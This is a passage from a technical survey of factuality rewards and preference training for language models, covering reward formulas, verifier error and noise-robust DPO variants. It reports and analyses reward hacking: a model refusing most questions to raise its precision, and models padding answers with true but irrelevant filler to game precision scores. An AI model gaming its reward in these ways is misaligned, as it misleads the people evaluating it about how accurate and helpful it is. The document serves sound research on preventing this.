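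Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the improvement that Ren and colleagues had reported. Over the same training, its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The percentage improved because the model attempted only 35 questions.

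In a long answer, the equivalent is to state one safe fact and stop. "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. I have no further details" has a precision of 1.00 and would beat the short answer with nine supported claims out of ten. Its smoothed precision is only .50 and its F1@20 about .10, so either formula would rank the nine-out-of-ten answer higher. Declining to say more is right when the model has no more correct facts to give, but the response gets the same score if the model could have given twenty correct facts.

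### Filler claims

Smoothing, detail terms and F1@K all discourage short answers, but not filler claims, which are supported but don't answer the prompt. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then offered many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim was supported, so the answer scored well for both precision and detail.

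Amatya and colleagues found similar answers from their own retrained model. Its answer to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez began with a disclaimer that it might have no information about him, followed by an explanation that garden designers consider climate and soil type. The answer had a smoothed precision of .93, which requires at least 13 claims. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced a history of the Shaolin Temple (.84), and one about Alexandre Hohagen produced the origins of his first name and surname (.75).

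Filler can raise a response's precision without correcting any of its errors. Suppose a model makes four claims about an obscure person and only one is supported, for a precision of .25. If it keeps the three false claims and adds twelve true statements about the person's profession, 13 of its 16 claims are supported and its precision is .81. Its detail level rises from 1 to 13, and its F1@20 rises from .08 to .72.

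### A relevance term

Chen and colleagues responded by adding a third term to their reward:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ·ln(1 + S) + μ·[judge prefers the response]

The bracket is 1 if a language model judges the response better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its claims. The judge considers overall quality as well as relevance, so the term could also favor clearer writing or better organization.

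The July 2026 revision of their paper reports how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed when they trained it online with different parts of this reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the base model's, so 50% means no difference. All figures are averages over six sets of prompts:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
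|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | .01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | .1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | .01 | .1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | .1 | .1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With smoothed precision alone, the model made more supported claims than before, so it didn't raise its score by saying less, but its win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding the detail term raised precision from 69.7% to 74.5%, although longer answers would normally be expected to be less precise because they have more room for errors. The win rate fell to 36.9%. The model made 8.7 more claims per response, including 8.3 more supported ones. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the responses that were true but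 less pertinent to the question.

Adding the relevance term to precision reversed the decline in win rate, raising it by 10.9 points while lowering precision by only 1.6 points and supported claims by only one per response. Adding a small detail term as well gave about four more supported claims and kept the win rate just above 50%. With the larger detail term, the model made 88% more supported claims than the base model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues used precision and relevance without the detail term for their main model.

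The weights explain some of this. With μ = .1, winning the judge's comparison counts as much as .10 of smoothed precision. Doubling the number of supported claims counts for about .007 when λ is .01 and .07 when λ is .1, so in the last row of the table, extra detail could nearly make up for a lost comparison.

All of this evidence comes from language models, which is its main weakness. Chen and colleagues had no human evaluation, and a fall in win rate could partly reflect GPT-4o's bias toward certain styles or lengths. However, they used the base model as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the final win rates, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned one judge's preferences.

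### From online rewards to ranked pairs

In online training, a model rewarded for filler writes more of it, and the reward then reinforces the extra filler in the next batch of responses. Offline labels can favor only as much filler as the samples already contain, which should slow the effect, but the formula still ranks the samples in the same way. If one of ten sampled answers about an obscure person changes the subject to immigration law, it could have the highest precision and become the chosen response in all nine of its pairs. Chen and colleagues' DPO model, trained on pairs ranked by precision, had a win rate of only 37.8%, so quality can drop in offline training too, though we don't know how much of this drop came from filler.

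The weights also work differently in standard DPO, where a term matters only if it reverses the order of two responses. In online training, even a small term has some influence on each update. A detail term with λ = .01 would change few DPO labels, because doubling the number of supported claims would make up for a difference of only .007 in smoothed precision. A relevance term with μ = .1 could change many more. Someone labeling pairs could also skip the reference response, have the judge compare the two candidates directly, and discard the pair if the more precise response is less relevant. Chen and colleagues didn't test either option on pairs.

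### What the retraining found

Amatya and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' training method and report that 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained at least one filler claim. They conclude that the model exploits the reward, and they show that average reward rises with the number of filler claims in a response.

Their other figures make it doubtful that the reward caused the filler. Among the methods that answer at length, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained filler, and the retrained model is at the low end. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the untuned model and by only 1.1 for the retrained one. The results on general instructions support their conclusion slightly better, since removing irrelevant claims there lowered precision by .153 for the retrained model and by .127 for the untuned one. In the hand-labeled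 sample, the filter also removed many relevant claims, so the true amount of filler is probably smaller for every model.

The retraining also doesn't settle whether a relevance term helps. Amatya and colleagues first trained without the term by mistake, then repeated the run with it. They found no measurable benefit, as scores on long answers differed by less than two points between the runs, with or without the relevance filter. But both runs lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and updated only a small set of added parameters. In the first run, the average reward rose by 0.014, far less than it varied from batch to batch. A model that has barely learned to raise its reward has had little opportunity to exploit it, so a relevance term would have little to correct. The runs therefore don't contradict Chen and colleagues' results from the full training.

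### One yes-or-no score for the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose giving up partial credit. (The first author is Tong Chen, while Xilun Chen led the work on the three-part reward.) Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, is

r(x, y) = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between response y and the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise

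where x is the prompt. The verifier reads the whole response together with eight retrieved passages and looks for contradictions in one pass. It needs no list of claims, so the problems of splitting text into claims disappear, and scoring runs two to four times faster than with VeriScore. The passages come from up to ten web pages per prompt, which the researchers collected before training.

Under this rule, adding filler to a response doesn't change its score. Twelve true statements about garden design leave the score at 0 if the response contains a false claim that the retrieved text contradicts, and at 1 if it doesn't. A model can still gain by replacing a risky answer with filler, since the reply about Diego Suarez would probably score 1. "I don't know" also scores 1, and so does an invented detail that doesn't appear in the retrieved text.

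The rule also favors short answers more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a probability c of contradicting the evidence, a response with T claims passes with probability (1 − c)^T. With c = .05, a response with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 50 claims only 8% of the time, although their average accuracy is the same. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to keep answers from becoming too short. When the penalty was too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty's weight prevented this.

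They compared the two kinds of reward on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares answers to general requests, and higher scores are better:

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

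The difference in unsupported claims is small. The AlpacaEval score is stronger evidence for Binary RAR, since it stayed nearly the same under Binary RAR but fell by 12.5 points under the VeriScore reward. According to Chen, Asai and colleagues, the VeriScore-trained model wrote more superficial text, replacing informative details with obvious statements.

Counts of claims in biographies support the researchers' view that Binary RAR made the model more selective. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the lost claims were unsupported. The model was also selective about which questions it declined to answer. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, it declined 55.2% of the questions. The published percentages imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions,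 while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

To find out which feature of the rule mattered, they tried three alternatives:

- VeriScore's precision, turned into a yes-or-no score with a threshold of .5. The result still depended on writing style, and answer quality fell.
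- The share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model learned to write true but less relevant statements.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier. The model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles.

The version that worked combined a yes-or-no score, a check for contradictions, and a verdict on the whole response. Neither the score nor the contradiction check was enough by itself.

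The comparison may overstate the advantage over a continuous reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues cite Chen, Kulikov and colleagues for their VeriScore baseline, but describe it without the relevance term. Given the ablation above, one would expect a reward without that term to lower answer quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues also say they stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore model they report is 23% below the untuned one on AlpacaEval, so they can't have applied that rule to it in the same way.

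The yes-or-no score can leave few usable preference pairs, because each pair needs one response that passes and one that fails. If k of ten responses pass, there are k(10 − k) usable pairs, which is 25 when half pass, 9 when one passes and none when all ten fail. If a model writes 30 claims per biography and the evidence contradicts 10% of them, each biography has about a 4% chance of passing, and all ten would fail for 65% of prompts. Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore to build their own DPO pairs for this reason. A yes-or-no score would work better for prompts with short answers, or for models that often write a whole response without a detectable error.

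### The two rewards side by side

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) provides a comparison by researchers who had proposed neither reward. They trained five models with each one as baselines for their own method, and their version of the VeriScore reward included the detail and relevance terms. The table gives averages over five sets of prompts, with GPT-5 running VeriScore. Each cell lists the untuned model, then the VeriScore reward, then Binary RAR:

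| Model | F1@K | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 / 59.9 / 59.7 | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 / 65.2 / 65.8 | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 / 69.2 / 68.5 | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 / 59.5 / 60.1 | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 / 68.0 / 68.1 | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

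The partial-credit and yes-or-no rewards finish less than one point apart in F1@K on every model, and neither is consistently ahead.

The Llama models show most clearly that F1@K can rise without an improvement in accuracy. With either reward, Llama-3.1-8B gained more than six points of F1@K, while its precision moved by at most 0.3 points and its recall rose by about 13. Llama-3.2-3B gained about four points of F1@K, although its precision fell by about two. Both models made more supported claims, but the share of their claims that were supported did not rise. Reporting only F1@K would have made this look like better factuality.

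The results also differ from those of the original study of Binary RAR. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it cut unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. In *Only Say What You Know*, the same model's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The studies used different training prompts (real chatbot requests in one, questions from an online forum in the other) and different software to score the biographies, and either could account for some of the gap. The later study was also presenting its own method, so there was less reason to tune its baselines.

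The evaluation doesn't test the main advantage claimed for Binary RAR, that answers remain as useful as before. It measures helpfulness as recall, min(S/K, 1), which a model can raise by adding filler. Testing the claim would require a judge to compare the relevance of responses from both trained models, with the relevance term included in the VeriScore reward.

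## How wrong verdicts become wrongly ordered pairs

A preference pair records only which of two responses scored higher, so a wrong verdict creates a wrong label only if it changes that order. Random errors often reverse pairs whose scores are close but seldom reverse pairs whose scores are far apart. Errors with a common cause, such as information missing from Wikipedia, can reverse a pair almost every time.

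### The chance of a reversal

Take two finished responses with n claims each. Every claim is already true or false, so only the verdicts are left to chance. As before, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability a and rejects a true one with probability b. Suppose for now that its errors on different claims are independent. A verdict on a true claim then has variance b(1 − b), and a verdict on a false claim has variance a(1 − a). If a share p of the claims are true, the variance of the measured precision is

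V = [p·b(1 − b) + (1 − p)·a(1 − a)] / n

The average difference between the two measured scores is (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂). If we treat this difference as normally distributed, the chance that the less accurate response scores higher is

P(reversal) ≈ Φ( −(1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂) / √(V₁ + V₂) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Let n = 20, a = .10 and b = .15, and suppose one response has 14 true claims and the other has 12. The variances are .0058 and .0056, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of .107. The average difference is .75 × .10 = .075, so the chance of a reversal is Φ(−.70), or about 24%. If the responses have 16 and 10 true claims, the standard deviation is the same but the average difference is .225, and the chance of a reversal falls to about 2%.

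The normal approximation ignores ties. With exactly 20 claims in each response, about 14% of the 14–12 pairs would tie and drop out, and about 20% of the rest would be ordered wrongly. Responses with different numbers of claims rarely tie, so 24% is usually the more useful figure. With the rough error rates that Amatya and colleagues' audit implies for biographies (a = .03, b = .32), that figure would be 30%.

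Label noise is the share of pairs in which the less accurate response is marked as chosen. If half the pairs in a dataset were like the 14–12 pair and half like the 16–10 pair, label noise would be about 13%, nearly all of it from the close pairs. Longer responses reduce label noise if the errors are independent. If the responses in the 14–12 pair had 80 claims each, with 56 and 48 of them true, the chance of a reversal would fall from 24% to 8%.

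### Errors that are not independent

Two answers to one question often contain some of the same claims. If two biographies both say that Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist and the verifier wrongly rejects this both times, both scores fall by the same amount and the order doesn't change. Suppose that the 14–12 pair has ten claims in common, eight of them true. Errors on those ten cancel, which lowers the chance of a reversal from 24% to 15%. (If the responses have different numbers of claims, the errors cancel only approximately.)

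This works only if the verifier gives the same verdict both times. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that repeating an identical fact-checking request can produce a different verdict. A pipeline could store each verdict and reuse it when the same claim recurs, but this would miss claims that are reworded.

Errors can also cluster within one response. For example, a biography might mention a teacher who shares a name with a politician, and the retriever might return the politician's page for every claim about the teacher. If the errors on any two of a response's n claims have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of about 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 20 claims and ρ = .1, this factor is 2.9, so the 20 verdicts are only as informative as about seven independent ones. The chance of reversing the 14–12 pair rises to 34%. Longer responses would help little, because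 no number of claims would be more informative than 1/ρ = 10 independent verdicts.

A gap in the knowledge source is worse because it can give the more accurate response a lower average score. Suppose five of the 14 true claims in the better response are about the person's teaching career, which the source doesn't cover. The verifier rejects all five and makes its usual errors on the rest. The better response now averages .41 and the other averages .55, so the pair is in the wrong order about 92% of the time. With 80 claims in the same proportions, this rises to over 99%, because having more claims reduces the random variation around each average.

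*LLMPEDIA* (2026) suggests how large such gaps can be. It checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model wasn't making more false statements about obscure subjects, but the data don't establish this, since some unverifiable claims may be false. They do show that a response's measured precision can be much lower on an obscure subject, even if the evidence contradicts almost none of its claims.

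### What a reversed pair does to training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) write in *PLC-DPO* that DPO turns a wrong label into "a direct gradient on the policy" (the model being trained). A reversed pair therefore pushes the model toward the less accurate response.

To see how much this matters across many pairs, let h be the preference gap, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, measured so that a positive h means the model favors the more accurate response. A correctly labeled pair pushes h up with weight σ(−h), and a reversed pair pushes it down with weight σ(h). If a share ε of similar pairs is reversed, the average push is

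(1 − ε)·σ(−h) − ε·σ(h) = σ(−h) − ε

At the start of training, h is 0, and the push has a weight of .50 with clean labels and .26 with 24% noise. When h reaches 1, the weight is .27 with clean labels and .03 with 24% noise. With a noise rate of ε, the push falls to zero when h = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.15 for 24% noise and 3.9 for 2% noise.

As long as ε is below one half, random reversals therefore slow training and limit how strongly the model prefers accurate answers, but they don't change which answers it prefers on average. If ε is above one half for some type of response, as in the example of the missing teaching career, DPO trains the model to prefer the less accurate response. Both conclusions assume that the model treats similar pairs alike. With enough passes over the data, it could also memorize individual wrong labels.

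### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually measure the damage from wrongly ordered pairs by reversing some labels on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this with T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts and replied in conversations. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and grouped them at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model scored the responses, and they treated its ranking as correct.

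Gao and colleagues then added noise in three ways. They flipped labels completely at random, flipped them with a higher probability for close pairs, or added a normally distributed error to each response's score and ranked the responses by the result. The third method is closest to what a verifier with random errors does. They trained on each set of labels with DPO and measured how often the larger model scored the trained model's response above the original model's.

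Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but did harm with 50% wrong. At a given noise rate, the type of noise made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because reversing two nearly equal responses should matter less than reversing two very different ones.

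If factuality labels behave the same way, 13% label noise would reduce the benefit but leave most of it. But Gao and colleagues measured general quality with an older and much smaller model than those in use today, and none of their noise types favored a particular kind of content. We can learn about random verifier errors from these experiments, but little about gaps in a source.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a more recent test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model. They trained it on 19,852 comparisons of answers to general requests and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO without added flips, so 50% means no loss:

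| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The other four methods change the DPO loss to allow for wrong labels.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

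Conservative DPO, or cDPO, applies a standard technique called label smoothing. It treats each label as probably right and possibly wrong:

L_c = (1 − ε)·L(y⁺, y⁻) + ε·L(y⁻, y⁺)

L(y⁺, y⁻) is the ordinary DPO loss with y⁺ as the chosen response, and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the two responses swapped. The weight on a pair falls from σ(−h) to σ(−h) − ε, so training stops increasing the model's preference for y⁺ once h reaches log((1 − ε)/ε), which prevents extreme confidence in any single label.

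However, real flips already reduce the average push, and smoothing reduces it again. When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped and the loss uses the same ε, the average push is σ(−h) − 2ε(1 − ε). At 24% noise, it reaches zero at h = 0.55, about half the gap that plain DPO reaches. This may be why cDPO did worse than DPO in the table. But the evidence on cDPO is mixed. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that cDPO slowed the decline in performance, although performance still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates.

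Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

L_r = [(1 − ε)·L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε·L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

To check that this works, write L for the loss with the correct label and L′ for the loss with the reversed one. A share 1 − ε of labels is correct and a share ε is reversed, so the average of the numerator is

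(1 − ε)·[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε·[(1 − ε)L′ − εL] = (1 − 2ε)L

The L′ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss that clean labels would have given.

This correction raises the weight on every pair to σ(−h) + ε/(1 − 2ε), without identifying which labels are wrong. At the start of training, with ε = .24, the weight is .96 instead of .50. The reversed pairs also push harder in the wrong direction, but the correct pairs outnumber them and the average push returns to .50. The correction also increases random variation. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of training, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 3.7 times as many at 24% noise and 25 times at 40%.

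They tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true scores, and they flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO with clean labels also reached 0.99. The task was easy, and they had removed pairs with nearly equal scores before flipping any labels. In Luo and colleagues' harder test, rDPO recovered only part of the loss even with the true flip rate.

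Both formulas assume that every pair has the same chance of being wrong and that someone knows or can tune this chance. Even random verifier errors break the equal-chance assumption, since the 14–12 pair has a 24% chance of reversal and the 16–10 pair only 2%. A single ε of .13 corrects the close pairs too little and the clear ones too much. The flips should also be independent, but one badly scored biography can cause errors in several pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues also made several pairs from each set of reviews, but they flipped each pair's label separately.

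PLC-DPO and RW-DPO estimate which labels are wrong by comparing them with the model's own preferences. PLC-DPO (Cho and colleagues) uses the preference gap to decide how far to treat each pair as correctly labeled, reversed or tied. If a pair looks like a tie, the loss discourages a strong preference either way. RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) gives full weight to pairs whose labels match the model's preference or contradict it only mildly. It lowers the weight of a pair as the contradiction grows, and can reverse the label.

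The win rates of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO in the table did not fall as the flip rate rose, even though neither method reliably found the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict. Both methods also beat DPO without any added flips, so some of their benefit must come from something other than repairing those flips.

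### When the flips have a cause

A stronger test is to make the flips depend on the content of the responses. Luo and colleagues did this in simulations with a simple model of preferences, where they could compare the learned preference with the true one. They flipped labels either at random or according to a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. The error below is the angle between the learned and true preference directions, in radians, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%:

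| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.383 | 0.592 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 |

At the same flip rates, label flips tied to a feature distorted the direction of the learned preference much more than random flips did, and no correction repaired more than a small part of the damage. rDPO reduced an error measure that also counts the preference's strength, but it didn't change the direction. For factuality labels, the feature could be the share of claims on topics that Wikipedia doesn't cover. A model trained on such labels would learn to avoid those topics, even with rDPO.

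A global correction can even make the bias worse. The pair with the missing teaching career gets the wrong label 92% of the time. At the start of training, plain DPO pushes toward the pair's less accurate response with an average weight of .42. With ε set to .13 for the whole dataset, rDPO raises this weight to .57. cDPO lowers it to .31 but also weakens the push from correctly labeled pairs.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO depend on wrong labels conflicting with the model's own preferences. But when a verifier makes the same mistake on thousands of pairs, the wrong labels are consistent with each other, so the model learns the pattern and its preferences come to match them.

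One alternative is to estimate how the chance of a flip depends on measurable features. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this with a method called FA-DPO and tests it on artificial flips that depend on features such as length. DPO was among the methods most sensitive to these flips, cDPO and rDPO were moderately robust, and FA-DPO did best. However, Luo and colleagues point out that FA-DPO's guarantee holds only if its model of the flips is correct. A labeler could give FA-DPO features such as the number of dates in a response or the length of the subject's Wikipedia page, but the method would still miss any cause that nobody had thought to measure.

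Research on online reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, mostly on math and code. They conclude that random errors mainly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop the model from improving or ruin it. In one study, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. As with filler, offline labels should be less vulnerable, because they can reward only what the existing samples contain.

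Corrections can still help when errors depend on content. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested two corrections on math problems with error rates that varied with the format of the answer, and both did better than uncorrected training. One of them, which divides by 1 − a − b, worked well when the researchers underestimated the error rates but got worse when they overestimated them. Since rDPO divides by 1 − 2ε, a labeler who is unsure of ε may do better to guess low. Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which a correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. This case is more worrying for factuality tuning because the verifier may have learned the same falsehoods as the model.

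### Several verifiers

Averaging the scores of several verifiers improves the labels before training starts. If three verifiers have the error rates above and err independently, the chance of reversing the 14–12 pair falls from 24% to 11%. However, language models often make the same mistakes, so their errors may not be independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main task was to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a verifier does. The majority vote of 100 people on each item served as the correct answer. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

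k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, φ was .39, so a calculation of the same form as the one for correlated claims makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

If verifiers of factual claims were equally correlated, using three would lower the chance of a reversal from 24% to 18%, and using nine would lower it to 15%. The number of verdicts needed would therefore grow much faster than the benefit. The true correlation could be higher or lower, since people disagree on many of the items in Kohli's datasets.

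Agreement is especially misleading when the judges work from memory. In an example from *JuryProbe* (2026), three models with no reference text accepted a claim that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games. All three rejected it when given a reference that put the number at 211. Retrieved evidence can therefore correct a mistake that several models share. But if all the verifiers read the same Wikipedia page, they will also share its gaps, and adding another source will help more than adding another verifier.

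The labeler can also abstain by dropping pairs with close scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, keeping only clear pairs improved training when close pairs were the ones most often reversed, even though the filter removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. They measured how clear a pair was with the model that defined the truth, which a real labeler doesn't have. A gap in the source can also produce a large difference in scores. Dropping all pairs with scores less than .10 apart would lower the share of reversals among the remaining 14–12 pairs from 20% to 14%, but raise it from 94% to 98% among those with the missing teaching career.

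### Keeping only pairs on which two metrics agree

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combine several scorers with abstention. They train models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The method doesn't split summaries into claims, and it needs no retrieval because the scorers check each summary against the document it summarizes.

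The two summaries in a pair are deliberately similar. The model writes one with beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at each step and then picks the most probable complete one. The other is either the second-best result of the same search or the result of always choosing the most probable next token. Similar summaries should differ less in style, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences that could affect the scores. They also have more content in common, so some scoring errors should cancel, as they do for shared claims.

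Two inexpensive metrics score both summaries. SBERTScore measures how similar the sentences of the summary are in meaning to those of the document. SummaC-Conv uses a model that judges whether parts of the document imply the summary. The numbers aren't on the same scale, so Ye and colleagues keep only each metric's preference:

vote of metric i = sign( Sᵢ(y₁, x) − Sᵢ(y₂, x) )

Here x is the document, y₁ and y₂ are the summaries, and Sᵢ is the metric's score. A pair enters DPO training only if both votes agree. In samples of 1,000 pairs for each model and dataset, the metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs.

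If each metric ordered 24% of the pairs wrongly and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 36% of the pairs, and only 9% of the pairs they agreed on would be in the wrong order. The observed disagreement is consistent with these assumptions but doesn't confirm them. For example, if both metrics gave higher scores to summaries that copy phrases from the document, they would agree on many wrong labels. Ye and colleagues did not have people check the order of the pairs, so the actual label noise is unknown.

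They trained four models and evaluated them with AlignScore, a metric of factual consistency that had no part in the labeling:

| Model | News, before | News, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

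The older models improved most, and the two newer ones gained 0.7 to 2.6 points. Part of the improvement may come from errors that the metrics share, because AlignScore and SummaC-Conv both test whether the document implies the summary. Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT sort the errors by type. It found more summaries without errors after training, and mostly fewer errors in nouns, predicates and quantities.

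Results with an earlier method, model-based preference optimization, show how much the labels matter. It always marks the beam-search summary as chosen because such summaries are more accurate on average. Training BART-large with these labels on similar pairs of news summaries lowered its AlignScore from 61.9 to 36.3. With labels from the two metrics on the same type of pair, the score rose to 86.1.

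The benefit of the agreement filter is less consistent. Ye and colleagues compared training with and without it for each model, dataset and way of making pairs. The filter raised AlignScore in 11 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5. The average gain was 1.5 points, but most of that came from BART-large and GPT-J on news articles, where the filter added about 6 to 8 points in three of the four comparisons. On Reddit posts, it helped the two newer models and slightly hurt the two older ones. The filter drops about 30% of the pairs, including some with correct labels, which could explain the losses. Using a single metric was riskier. SummaC-Conv alone lowered the DeepSeek model's score on Reddit posts from 89.1 to 85.6 with one type of pair.

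The tuned models also wrote more abstract summaries with fewer details. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compared the overall quality of summaries from before and after preference training, using 500 documents per dataset. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, it preferred the tuned model's summary 39% to 51% of the time, with only one combination above 50%. As with precision, a model can improve its consistency score partly by leaving out details that might be wrong.

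The results are encouraging for tasks that supply their own evidence, but they don't show that agreement between scorers would work as well for open-domain claims. In summarization, as with the hospital records, an unsupported detail is an error even if it is true, so the document can't have gaps the way Wikipedia does. Two verifiers checking a biography against the same retrieved passages could both reject the true claims about a teaching career, so the filter would keep the reversed pair.

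## Choosing pairs and setting the margin

Ten responses to a prompt make 45 possible pairs, and some are better training examples than others. Most selection rules use the score margin, the difference in measured score between the chosen and the rejected response. The loss margin is a separate term in the training objective that requires a larger preference gap for some pairs. Ordinary DPO has no loss margin, so it treats two pairs alike even if one has a score margin of .40 and the other .05.

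### One prompt under different rules

Suppose a model answers the same prompt four times, with these (invented) results:

| Response | Supported claims | Precision | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | .90 | 150 |
| B | 27 of 36 | .75 | 260 |
| C | 21 of 30 | .70 | 240 |
| D | 12 of 24 | .50 | 250 |

Tian and colleagues kept every pair that wasn't tied. Lin and colleagues did the same for biographies, but for general instructions they sampled four responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They also tried keeping every pair with a score gap of at least 0.2.

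Chen and colleagues keep one pair per prompt for their DPO baseline. They take the pair with the widest gap in precision, but the gap must be above .1 and the lengths must be similar:

|1 − l_c / l_r| ≤ .1

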